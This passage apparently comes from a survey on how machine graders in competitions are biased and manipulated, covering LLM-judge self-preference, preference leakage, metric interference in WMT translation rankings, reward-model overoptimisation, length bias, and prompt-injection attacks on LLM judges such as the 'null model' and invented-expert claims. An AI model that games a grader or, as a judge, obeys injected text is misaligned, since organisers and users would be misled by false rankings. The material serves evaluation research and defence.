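| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Eight of the 20 models favoured themselves, nine favoured the others, and three showed no clear bias.

These figures depend on the two scoring models correctly identifying which answers are equal in quality. The models' scores for the same answers had a correlation of only 0.66. Yang and colleagues also had three experts group answers of similar quality, and deliberately focused on close cases. The experts' groups agreed with the automatic classification for 79.8% of pairs.

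A second difficulty is that the baseline probably can't remove general preferences for a style, although Yang and colleagues intend it to. It does correct for judges that often change their verdict after the swap. If a judge likes bullet points and compares two other models' answers, either answer may be the one that has them, so the preference averages out of the baseline. But if the judge always uses bullet points itself, the preference helps its own answers every time. A positive bias may therefore come from a shared style, even if the judge doesn't recognise its own answers. The judge's model benefits whichever is the cause, but a style preference also helps every other contestant that writes in the same way.

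Some LLM judges thus favour their own outputs, while others underrate them. A bias the size of LongCat-Flash-Chat's could easily reorder a close contest, and underrating distorts a ranking just as much. More capable judges aren't always less biased, and the same judge can behave differently from one task to another, so organisers have to test their chosen judge on the competition's own task.

Yang and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias by changing the prompt. They had the judge pick a winner on each of five criteria (relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity), and the answer that won on most of them won the comparison. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

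### Hiding who wrote the answer

Mahbub and Feng found that judges that could pick out their own answers also tended to prefer them when those answers were wrong, with a correlation of 0.63. If a judge favours answers because it recognises them as its own, disguising them should reduce the bias, so they had a separate LLM replace two words in each of the judge's answers with synonyms.

This small rewording helped a little. On questions where only the rival's answer was correct, Mistral Small chose the right answer 33.5% of the time instead of 26.8%, so it still chose its own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. Three other judges in a follow-up test gained a little over three points each. Human raters saw no difference in quality between the original and reworded answers. The rewording had much less effect on judges that hadn't written the answers, which suggests that authorship mattered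 to some extent.

Mahbub and Feng then had each judge paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. The bias grew, although the researchers had expected it to shrink further, and the judges became better at identifying their own answers. With no difference in style left, the judges could distinguish the answers only by what each one claimed, and picked the claim they agreed with.

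To separate style from agreement, the researchers swapped the explanations, pairing the rival's correct choice with the judge's reasoning and the judge's wrong choice with the rival's. The three stronger judges accepted the correct choice more often when it came with their own reasoning, but the two weaker ones became less accurate. Style and agreement both matter, but rewording can remove only style unless it changes what the answer claims. A judge still has to rely on its own assessment of what is correct, and when that assessment is wrong, it will favour its own answer over a correct one.

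Disguising answers with synonyms can also make a judge less accurate. When Mahbub and Feng included the questions that the judge had answered correctly, the synonyms raised overall accuracy for six of nine judges but lowered it for the other three, most of all for DeepSeek-V3.

Mahbub and Feng also recommend the simpler precaution of not letting a model judge comparisons that include its own answers. This does not prevent bias toward contestants that have learned from the judge.

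### Preference leakage

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured preference leakage by first having GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then trained three copies of a smaller model, Mistral 7B, each on one model's answers. They started from a version without chatbot training so that it would not already have learned another model's habits. The three models that had supplied the answers then judged the trained copies in pairs on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.

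Both teachers judged the same answers, so a real difference in quality between two students should affect both sets of verdicts. The preference leakage score measures the disagreement between the teachers. It is the percentage by which a student's win rate from its own teacher exceeds its average win rate from both teachers, averaged over the two students. If each teacher gave its own student 62% of the wins and the other student 38%, both students would average 50%, and the score would be 12/50, or 24%.

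The score was 23.6% for the students of GPT-4o and Gemini, close to this example, and 16.4% for those of Llama and Gemini, but −0.1% for those of GPT-4o and Llama. Another set of students, based on the larger Qwen 2.5 14B, showed the same pattern with slightly higher scores. A score near zero doesn't prove that a judge is fair, because GPT-4o and Llama may prefer similar answers. Each would then favour both students, and the bias wouldn't show in the score.

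Li and colleagues then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data, using the GPT-4o and Gemini pair with Mistral students:

| Relation of the judge to the writer of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same maker and series (e.g. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o) | 8.9% |
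| Same maker, different series (e.g. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o) | 2.8% |

The second row shows that the preference can pass through an intermediate model with little loss. The last two rows give only indirect evidence about family preference, because the judges rated answers from students of a related model rather than the related model's own.

Leakage increased with the share of training data that came from the teacher, with no clear threshold below which it disappeared. The method of training mattered more. When the students learned from the teacher's choices between pairs of answers instead of from answers it had written, the leakage score was only 5.2%.

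Unlike self-preference, leakage doesn't seem to depend on recognition, since the judges were generally no better than chance at identifying their own students' answers. Yet a small classifier could tell which of the three students had written an answer 82% of the time, so the answers clearly differed depending on the teacher. The differences were partly stylistic. In a later test with Gemini 2.0 in place of Gemini 1.5, using a model to rewrite the answers in a neutral style cut the leakage score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%.

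Paraphrasing was less successful on real comparisons with human labels. Li and colleagues took pairs in which one answer came from a student of GPT-4, such as Vicuna, and measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured the student's answer than the other answer. The gap was 17.8 points before paraphrasing and 18.7 after. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced it to 15.6. The best method, which estimated a correction from a separate set of examples, reduced it to 7.3.

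Competition organisers also have trouble finding out which contestants are related to the judge, because most developers don't disclose their training data. It is also unclear how much leakage affects existing leaderboards. Li and colleagues found that three Vicuna models ranked on average 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 is the judge, than on a leaderboard based on human votes. Three models are too few to support much of a conclusion, and the two leaderboards also differ in other ways.

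### Tests written by the grader

A model can also gain an advantage by writing the test. Organisers may want an LLM to write tests because contestants quickly master published ones, and for some languages hardly any exist. *Silencer* (2025) applied the idea of self-bias to test writing, and *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) examined what happens when one model both writes and grades the test.

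Researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 to write texts in Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. All three models translated every text into English and then graded the translations. The researchers measured bias as how many places higher a model ranked itself than the other two models ranked it, so the maximum was two places. They had an unrelated trained metric do the grading to isolate the effect of writing the test, and used texts written by people to isolate the effect of grading.

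| Model | Writes the test only | Grades only | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

All three models had a larger bias when they both wrote and graded the test than when they only wrote it, and each ranked its own translations first. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound. Claude's combined bias is larger than the sum of its separate biases, but GPT-4.1's is smaller than its bias from grading alone. The middle column comes from a separate breakdown by translation direction, so small differences between it and the other columns mean little.

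The test-writing bias probably arises because the models write poorly in these languages, each in its own way. About 22% of Gemini's texts in Aymara and Bemba contained heavy repetition, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's. Models translated their own repetitive texts better than competing models did. When the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara, the bias was never more than 0.15 places in either direction. The bias was also much smaller for chat prompts in English and Korean than for those in Bemba and Aymara.

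An organiser can reduce the test-writing bias by generating more texts than needed and keeping the most varied. Gemini's bias was 0.17 with the 50 most varied of 200 texts and 0.24 with the 50 most repetitive. GPT-4.1's was 0.20 and 0.30, and Claude's disappeared with the varied texts.

All these figures use the average judgement of the other two models as the correct answer, but those models have biases of their own. The bias matters less when contestants differ widely in quality. When the same three models wrote and graded a Bemba test for three weaker open models, all three graders ranked the weaker models in the same order.

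## Contestants who use the grader inside their own systems

Even a contestant unrelated to the grader can benefit from its errors by running the grader, or a similar one, on its own drafts and submitting the draft that scores best. Translation teams do this openly because it often produces better translations. Of the 36 teams at WMT25, Kocmi and colleagues count 11 that used minimum Bayes risk decoding, one version of this technique, and nine that mentioned quality estimation, another version.

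### Two ways to choose among drafts

A language model can produce many translations of the same sentence. Re-ranking means generating several and using a program to pick the one to submit.

With quality estimation, a metric that needs no reference translation scores each candidate, and the program takes the highest score:

chosen translation = the candidate *y* with the highest m(source, y)

CometKiwi, the reference-free relative of COMET, is a common choice for *m*.

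Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding instead picks the candidate that is most similar on average to the other candidates. With *N* candidates and a similarity measure *u*, the rule is:

chosen translation = the candidate *y* with the highest (1 / (N − 1)) × Σ u(y, y′), summed over all other candidates y′

The measure *u* is often COMET itself, with each of the other candidates used in turn as the reference. Nobody knows which translation is right, so the method treats the candidates as a sample of the possibilities and picks the one with the lowest expected (average) loss, which statisticians call "risk".

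Suppose a system produces three versions of the caterpillar sentence, and the similarities are 0.8 between A and B, 0.6 between A and C, and 0.7 between B and C:

| Candidate | Similarity to the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A: "The very hungry caterpillar hatched" | 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.70 |
| B: "The hungry caterpillar hatched" | 0.8 and 0.7 | 0.75 |
| C: "The famished larva hatched" | 0.6 and 0.7 | 0.65 |

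MBR decoding selects B, even though B omits the "very" that A keeps. The method is good at avoiding unusual errors, since a candidate with "ate" would resemble few of the others, but the most typical candidate isn't always the best. MBR decoding also takes more computation than quality estimation. For 100 candidates, it needs 9,900 scores instead of 100, because each pair is scored twice, as COMET can give a different result when the two translations swap roles.

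### Why the chosen draft scores too high

A metric's score for a translation is the translation's true quality plus some error. The candidate with the highest score is therefore likely to be better than average, but the metric is also likely to overrate it.

Suppose quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 5 points. The scores then have a standard deviation of about 7.1. The highest of eight such scores is on average 1.42 standard deviations, or about 10 points, above the mean. Quality and error vary equally, so each contributes half of this gain, and the chosen translation is only about 5 points better than an average candidate. With 100 candidates, the apparent gain is nearly 18 points and the real one nearly 9.

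Using the metric to choose which translations to submit can reverse a ranking. If system P's candidates have an average quality of 70, choosing from eight for each sentence might raise the average quality of its submissions to 75, while the metric scores them at 80. System Q submits its first drafts, which have an average quality of 77 and an average score of 77. People would put Q ahead by 2 points, but the metric puts P ahead by 3. A longer test wouldn't help, because P selects this way on every sentence.

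The real share of the gain depends on how much the candidates differ in quality:

real share = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If the candidates' quality has a standard deviation of only 2.5 points while the error stays at 5, the real share falls from 50% to 20%. This is likely with strong systems, since most of their drafts are good.

Some evidence suggests that trained metrics distinguish poorly among good translations. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) took about 200 English texts each for Chinese and Russian from WMT25, drew eight systems' translations of each text at random, and compared the metrics' rankings with human scores. The best trained metric reached a Kendall's tau of only 0.05 for Chinese and 0.09 for Russian, where 0 is chance. For Chinese, the six metrics tested ranked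 first the translation that people rated highest in 14–18% of cases, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

The human scores are noisy, which limits how high any grader's tau could be. But the best LLM judges reached 0.23 and 0.31 against the same scores, so noise alone doesn't explain the metrics' lower values. The candidates came from different systems, whereas a contestant usually chooses among its own drafts. Those drafts probably differ less in quality, which would make them even harder to rank with the metrics.

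### Tower-70B at WMT24

At WMT24, people judged translations for 11 language pairs. Tower-70B, a system from the translation company Unbabel, came first in the automatic ranking for all of them. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report that human judges put it in the top group for only eight. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an LLM that the organisers had added for comparison, reached the top group for nine. (Systems that are too close to separate share a group.)

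The organisers say the "likely" explanation is that Tower-70B used COMET for MBR decoding and their automatic ranking also used COMET. This fits the calculation above. Researchers could test it directly by having people judge Tower-70B's translations with and without the re-ranking step.

Tower-70B was still the most successful system that any team entered that year. COMET inflated the lead of a system that was already very good, which is hard to notice without human judges. A weak system at the top of the ranking would have raised suspicion immediately.

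### The automatic ranking at WMT25

For 2025, the organisers changed their automatic ranking, which they call AutoRank. They hoped that the two LLM judges among its five graders would offset the advantage of systems that re-rank with trained metrics. Kocmi and colleagues describe the calculation for each language pair:

1. Each grader's scores for a system are averaged over the whole test.
2. The averages are put on a common scale: z = (system's score − median score) / (best score − 25th percentile). The bottom quarter of systems doesn't affect the divisor, so a few very bad systems can't squeeze the rest together.
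3. Each system's five *z* values are averaged with equal weight.
4. The results are stretched so that the best system gets 1 and the worst gets a number equal to the number of systems.

Applying the second and third steps to the published scores for English–Czech gives these values for the two leading systems:

| Grader | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (LLM judge) | 0.60 | 0.69 |
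| Command A (LLM judge) | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| MetricX (trained metric) | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| XCOMET (trained metric) | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| CometKiwi (trained metric) | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Average | 0.66 | 0.51 |

Both machine judges put Gemini slightly ahead, but all three trained metrics put Shy-hunyuan-MT far ahead, and their large margins decided the result. With the two judges alone, Shy-hunyuan-MT would have come third, behind Gemini and GPT-4.1. Human judges placed it second for Czech, so the machine judges' order was close to the human one here, although GPT-4.1 was grading itself.

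The organisers don't list re-ranking among Shy-hunyuan-MT's methods. The system had learned during training to produce translations that two of the graders score highly, so it didn't need to choose among drafts.

Laniqo, a small system that used both MBR decoding and quality estimation, is a clearer case of re-ranking. For Estonian, it came eighth in the automatic ranking, but human judges placed it between 12th and 17th. XCOMET scored it at 0.602, above Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.590, while the GPT-4.1 judge gave Laniqo 68.1 out of 100 and Gemini 90.7.

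Other systems that re-ranked also did well with human judges. Algharb and Wenyiil both used the two methods, and Algharb placed first for Chinese while Wenyiil finished in the top three for Ukrainian. An organiser therefore can't correct the ranking by subtracting a fixed number of points from every team that re-ranks, because the share of the gain that is real differs between systems.

### Scoring with a different metric

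An obvious precaution is to score contestants with a metric they didn't use. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (Pombal et al., 2025) examines how well this works. It calls the underlying problem metric interference, which occurs when a developer uses a metric to build a system and evaluators then score the system with the same metric or a related one.

The two cases studied were re-ranking and filtering training data, where a developer keeps only the example translations that a metric scores highly. A model trained on the filtered examples learns to produce translations that the metric scores highly, including those it scores too highly. Developers can easily cause this interference by accident. At WMT25, the organisers supplied CometKiwi scores to help teams filter the recommended training data, and a larger CometKiwi model was one of the five graders in AutoRank.

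Pombal and colleagues found that interference strongly distorted the scores of individual translations even when the scoring metric wasn't the one the developer had used, because related metrics make many of the same errors. In the earlier example, re-ranking added 5 points of real quality and 5 points of error. If the organiser scores with a second metric whose errors are equally large and have a correlation of 0.6 with the first metric's, 3 of the 5 points of error remain on average. All 5 would be removed only if the two metrics' errors were unrelated.

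Trained metrics are likely to share errors because their developers use much the same human ratings and often start from the same language model. Kocmi and colleagues acknowledge that the scores of different trained metrics tend to be highly correlated, so averaging more of them gives limited protection.

Researchers still take this precaution. Wu and colleagues used CometKiwi to select among drafts, then scored the selected drafts with COMET and MetricX. This is a fair comparison of two methods of generating drafts, because CometKiwi selected the final translation for both, but it is less fair to the third method, which used no re-ranking.

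Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MintAdjust, which uses the scores of less exposed metrics to estimate what the affected metric's score would have been without the interference. The Czech results from WMT25 show why this can work. The two LLM judges gave Laniqo 67.3 and 69.9 points, and gave CUNI-SFT and AyaExpanse-8B almost the same. XCOMET scored those two systems at 0.468 and 0.457 but Laniqo at 0.608. Judging by the other two systems, Laniqo would normally have scored about 0.46, so much of the remaining 0.15 is probably interference.

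On WMT24 data, MintAdjust ranked both translations and systems more accurately than the leading metrics for most language pairs. The advantage was greatest among high-quality systems, where competitions are usually decided. It also outperformed the version of AutoRank that the organisers used that year. But the method needs at least one metric that the contestants have not optimised for, and a team that knows the full list of graders can optimise for all of them.

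### LLM judges on both sides at WMT26

By 2026, many developers had switched from trained metrics to LLM judges. *North Small Translate* (2026) uses GPT-5.6 Sol to score a translation system from Cohere, on the grounds that XCOMET and MetricX no longer agree well with human judgments. Contestants can also use LLM judges inside their systems, so the same problem applies to the new graders.

Wu and colleagues did so in their WMT26 entry. For each text, their system works as follows:

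1. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 each write eight translations. After the first one, each model sees its previous attempt and tries to improve it.
2. Gemini 3.5 Flash compares every pair of translations by the same model, in both orders. A translation gains a point for a win and loses one for a defeat.
3. The best translation from each model is compared with all eight from the other model, and the one with more points in total is submitted.

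This takes 142 comparisons per text, while a full tournament among all 16 translations would take 240. In the test on WMT25 data, the chosen judge picked people's top-rated translation 20% of the time for Chinese and 36% for Russian. The trained metrics did so at most 18% of the time for either language. So the judge probably selects for real quality more than a trained metric would, especially in Russian.

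However, it also selects for Gemini's biases. An organiser who scored this entry with a Gemini model would overrate it for the same reason that COMET overrated Tower-70B. Gemini 3.5 Flash also wrote half of the candidates, so any self-preference could affect the last step.

A machine ranking of the WMT26 entries shows how hard such effects are to detect without human verdicts. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) used an LLM judge to rank the systems in 21 language pairs. Wayfinder, Lumen and GPT 5.5 were consistently near the top, and small open models near the bottom. The title of Lumen's paper mentions "quality-aware training", and Wayfinder's developers describe a system that combines several translations and checks the result. If either system used an LLM judge in these steps, the ranking, though plausible, may partly reflect similar scoring tendencies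 in the two judges.

*Hy-MT3* (2026) is a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team on its newer translation models. The team built its own grader, TransRubric, to measure progress and "to guide model development", which can easily cause metric interference. The report also includes scores from a second LLM judge, which offer a partial check. On the WMT26 texts, TransRubric ranks the largest Hy-MT3 model third among the systems that don't reason before answering, and the second judge ranks it fourth. These rankings show little sign of interference, although the two LLM judges may share errors.

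The same scores do show a possible case of self-preference. TransRubric averages the verdicts of two models, one of which is DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. When allowed to reason, that model comes first across all the team's general translation tests, about two points ahead of the next system, but it comes fourth under the second judge, which is based on an OpenAI model.

All of these scores come from machines. For the human evaluation, Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the organisers' findings paper, subtitled "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale", in the programme for the November 2026 conference in Budapest.

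### When more optimisation makes outputs worse

In the calculations so far, re-ranking always improves the translations, though by less than the metric indicates. Stronger optimisation can make them worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) is the classic demonstration of this effect, in chatbots.

Researchers in one study used a large reward model in place of human judges, because measuring true quality at every stage would have taken an enormous number of human verdicts. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's verdicts, then optimised a chatbot against one of the smaller models and tracked the scores it received from both. The smaller model's scores kept rising, while the large model's rose at first, levelled off and then fell.

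One of their methods was to generate *n* answers and keep the one with the highest score, which is the same as re-ranking by quality estimation. They found that the true gain roughly followed this formula:

true gain = d × (α − β × d), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1) / n)

Here *d* measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the chatbot would normally write, and α and β depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, choosing from 8 answers gives a true gain of 0.86. The gain peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers and falls back to 1.02 with a million. Using larger reward models and training them on more data each reduced the decline.

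Normally distributed errors can't explain such a fall, because quality would make up the same share of the gain in score however many candidates there were. The fall requires rare outputs that the grader greatly overrates. Suppose one draft in 1,000 is worthless but gets a perfect score. A team that picks from 8 drafts will submit such a draft less than 1% of the time. With 1,000 drafts the figure is 63%, and with 5,000 it is over 99%. When there are few drafts, adding more mostly turns up better ones, so quality rises at first and then collapses.

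Later work supports this account. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved that when extreme errors are common enough, a system can reach an arbitrarily high reward without becoming any more useful. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train a model on human preferences without a separate reward model. In some cases the decline began before the model had gone through its training data once.

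A translation team that chooses from a few dozen drafts is probably still on the rising part of the curve, where the main harm is an inflated score. Training against a grader can go much further, because each round builds on the changes made in earlier rounds. The developers of a system like Shy-hunyuan-MT would need people to judge its translations from successive stages of training to find out where it lies on the curve.

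## Answers written to please the grader

A team can also raise its score without re-ranking its drafts, because many of the features that graders reward are well known. For example, it can train a model to write longer answers or use more lists. Some teams could even put text in their answers that interferes with the grading.

### Length and formatting

Long answers are often better than short ones, so a preference for them isn't necessarily a bias. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) compares several LLM judges with people on 2,500 human annotations from AlpacaEval. People preferred the longer answer 64% of the time, compared with 68% for GPT-4 and 78% for Llama 3 70B. Only the excess over the human rate suggests bias, and for GPT-4 it is small.

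A small bias in a grader can matter once contestants exploit it. AlpacaEval's developers originally didn't control for length because people also preferred longer answers. When AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, contestants gained far more from length than they probably would have with human judges, who eventually lose patience with padding. Some LLM judges apparently keep favoring longer answers. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites evidence that GPT-4 preferred long answers even when they were wrong.

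Newer judges seem less easily swayed by length, although the evidence is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias in any of their 21 judges on MT-Bench. The highest value was 0.010, for GPT-4o-mini, and they describe the effect as an order of magnitude smaller than in studies of 2023 models. But *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested answers deliberately padded with filler, and three judges, one of them a Llama model, preferred the padded version, with bias scores between +0.24 and +0.44. Claude slightly preferred the shorter one (−0.12), and GPT-4o was nearly neutral (−0.04). When the shorter answer was a complete answer cut short, all five judges usually chose the complete one.

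Both results can be true. Length may explain little about verdicts on ordinary answers, while padding still fools some judges. The padding test is more relevant to a competition, since contestants can pad their answers as much as they like.

Tone and style can also affect a grader's verdict. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) studied judges that screen outputs for harmful content and found that changing only an output's style could shift their error rate by up to 24 percentage points. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites a finding by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant that an apology at the start of an answer shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. Both results concern safety judgements, where an apologetic tone resembles a refusal, so the effect may be smaller in a contest for essays or translations.

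According to the Ukrainian news report *ШІ не здатен адекватно оцінювати тексти, написані людиною*, from 24 Канал, a team led by the University of Cambridge had Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 essays by psychology students. Unlike the human markers, the models gave higher marks for length, a wide vocabulary and complex sentences. A student or contestant could easily add more of all three to get a higher mark.

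Contestants can also tailor their writing to the grading prompt. In one writing contest with LLM judges, the prompt reserved scores of 8 or above for essays that "genuinely surprised" the judge. In *What is good writing?*, jonasmoman suspects that this line makes the judge overvalue novelty. A contestant who has read the prompt can aim for surprise at the expense of everything else.

### The length-controlled win rate

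AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length with a regression, a statistical model that estimates how much each of several factors contributed to a result. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, use it to estimate what a contestant's win rate would have been if its answers had been as long as the baseline's. For each prompt, the model is:

P(contestant beats baseline) = σ(a + φ × tanh(d / s) + c)

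- *a* is the difference in strength between the contestant and the baseline.
- *d* is the length of the contestant's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and *s* is the standard deviation of these differences.
- φ (phi) measures how strongly length affects the verdicts on this contestant.
- *c* adjusts for the difficulty of the prompt.

The function tanh levels off at 1, so extra length has less and less effect. An answer that is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's gets a value of 0.76, and one that is three standard deviations longer gets 0.995.

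A program finds the values that best fit the judge's verdicts. It then sets *d* to zero for every prompt, which removes the length term, and averages the resulting probabilities.

Suppose a contestant has a strength of *a* = −0.4 and a length effect of φ = 1, and its answers are typically one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Ignoring prompt difficulty, its expected win rate is σ(−0.4 + 0.76), or about 59%. With the length difference set to zero, the rate falls to σ(−0.4), or about 40%, so the contestant appeared better than the baseline only because its answers were longer.

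This correction works because how much longer a contestant's answers are than the baseline's varies from prompt to prompt. The program can therefore compare verdicts on prompts where the difference was large with verdicts on prompts where it was small.

To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues asked models to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible. The table shows the win rates in per cent:

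| Contestant | Measure | Concise | Normal | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | Raw | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| | Length-controlled | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | Raw | 9.4 | 15.8 | 23.2 |
| | Length-controlled | 21.6 | 30.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | Raw | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 |
| | Length-controlled | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |

Before the correction, adding one sentence to the prompt to ask for detail raised Claude 2.1 well above the normal version of GPT-4, but with the correction the two are level. The request still raises Claude's score by 5 points, though some of that gain may reflect better answers, since more detail can make an answer more useful.

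The correction also brought the leaderboard closer to human opinion. Its Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The improvement is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07), so it could be partly luck. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which writes short answers, climbed 20 places, while several open models with long answers fell eight places. Dubois and colleagues think that developers of open models may have been exploiting the length bias, because they often used AlpacaEval as a target.

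A correction gives contestants something new to exploit. If a team cuts its weak answers down to a few characters, the regression may attribute their losses to length and predict a high win rate at equal length. When the researchers did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was only 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%. They then added a penalty that makes the program attribute poor results to the model before attributing them to length. This reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

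It is also debatable whether the effect of length should be removed at all. AdapAlpaca, a variant discussed in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, compares answers of similar length instead of correcting the verdicts afterwards. Its developers argue that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. Neither approach suits a contest where knowing how much to write is part of the task. A summary twice as long as it should be is a worse summary, and an organiser probably wants the score to reflect that.

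The same regression could include other features, such as the number of lists. But someone has to suspect that a feature influences the grader before adding it, and a determined contestant can look for one that nobody has thought of.

### One text for every question

Zheng, Pang and colleagues tested an extreme case of this in an experiment presented at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. They built a "null model", a program that returns the same text whatever the question. The text contained no useful information, so a person would never prefer it to a real answer. The judge on all three benchmarks was a November 2023 version of GPT-4.

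Their first attempts simply praised themselves or asked the judge for a high score, and won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2. The researchers then wrote a text by hand that exploited the layout of the judge's prompt, and improved it with an automated search:

| Benchmark | Handwritten text | After the search | Best verified real system |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled win rate) | 76.8% | 86.5% | 57.5% |
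| Arena-Hard-Auto (win rate) | 67.2% | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench (score from 1 to 10) | 7.75 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The figures for real systems date from before October 2024. On AlpacaEval 2, the length correction raised the null model's win rate by nearly 10 points, from a raw 76.9%, because its text was short.

An LLM judge is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an answer contains text that the judge mistakes for part of the organiser's prompt. This can happen because the judge receives the organiser's instructions, the question and the contestants' answers as one stream, separated only by more text. It has to work out which parts are instructions and which are material to assess. A formula such as BLEU has other weaknesses, but it can't mistake a contestant's words for an instruction.

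The researchers developed their text without using the test questions. They didn't need them because the attack targeted the prompt around the questions, which stays the same throughout the test. Instead, they searched for a single text that worked on all of a few questions from a separate public collection. With Llama 3 8B as the judge, access to the test questions raised the length-controlled win rate only slightly, from 95.4% to 99.8%.

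But the search required repeated access to the judge. The handwritten text that worked on GPT-4 won only 2.9% of comparisons with Llama 3 8B as the judge and 0.4% with Llama 3 70B. The win rates rose after the researchers ran a new search for each judge. They suggest that GPT-4 may have been more vulnerable because it follows instructions better, in which case a more capable judge isn't necessarily safer.

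### Defences against manipulation

Judging each pair in both orders is the usual remedy for position bias, but it didn't stop the null model, because the model's text was written to win from either position. Zheng, Pang and colleagues also tried two defences designed for such attacks.

The first was to keep the real grading prompt secret and publish only paraphrased versions. The researchers developed their text using the paraphrases, then tested it on the original prompt with Llama 3 8B as the judge. The text still achieved a length-controlled win rate of 92.1%.

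The second was a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. Random-looking strings have a high perplexity, so a filter might catch them. To avoid rejecting legitimate answers, the researchers set the limit at the highest perplexity among the baseline's own outputs. The handwritten text was below this limit, so the filter did not catch it.

A person who read a few of the null model's answers would notice the problem immediately, and a program could detect that they were identical. But the method also works when a contestant adds the text to real answers, and it reached win rates above 90% with answers from GPT-3.5. The researchers warn that someone could use an LLM to write less conspicuous versions.

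The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes RobustJudge, a broader test that covered 15 attacks, 7 defences and 12 judge models. The judges were vulnerable across many tasks and model families, and some of the simplest attacks were among the most effective. Breaking the text into different fragments before the judge reads it and using another LLM to detect attacks each gave some protection. The wording of the grading prompt alone could change a judge's robustness by up to 40 percentage points, so organisers can gain a lot by testing several prompts against known attacks.

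Translation was much more vulnerable than mathematics or logic in these tests. According to the survey, this is because an attack on a text-focused task can exploit surface features of the language without having to make sense. This is a problem for competitions, which need LLM judges mostly for text-focused tasks.

RobustJudge dates from 2025, so even this survey provides little evidence about the newest judges. The null-model scores come from a judge that is now almost three years old, and the same text may not work today. The underlying weakness remains as long as judges read instructions and answers in the same input.

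### Invented experts

Manipulating a machine grader doesn't have to involve technical methods. No More Marking, an organisation that runs writing assessments for schools, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet make 398 comparisons between stories by 10-year-olds, using pairs that teachers had already judged. In a second round, the organisation added claims from two invented experts to the prompt, both saying that the weaker story was better. The model changed 75% of its decisions to match these claims, and its agreement with the teachers fell to 15%.

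This shows how much the model deferred to apparent authority, but a contestant normally cannot edit the grading prompt. *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2025) distinguishes attacks through the prompt from attacks by the author of the text being judged. No More Marking tried the second kind on one pair of stories by adding expert opinions to the end of each. Claude reversed its verdict and gave a plausible explanation about spelling and organisation that did not mention the added text. An organiser who read only the explanation would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

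No More Marking got the same reversal each time it repeated the test, but the model was set to give its most probable answer, so the repeats add little evidence. One pair of stories shows that the attack can work, but not how often. The test also changed both stories, whereas a contestant can change only their own.

No More Marking has since become far more positive about machine grading, and titled a later post *AI is uncannily good at judging writing*. A reader asked whether the organisation had tested the system on writers who knew an AI would mark their work. High agreement with teachers on ordinary schoolwork doesn't answer that question, because the children weren't trying to influence the grader.

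*Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) reports that judges also defer to authority after giving a verdict. Their verdicts were stable when they were asked the same thing again, but they often reversed them when challenged, especially by someone claiming authority. These reversals reduced agreement with people and changed benchmark rankings. Most competitions don't let contestants argue with the judge, but an organiser who used an LLM to handle appeals would be allowing it.

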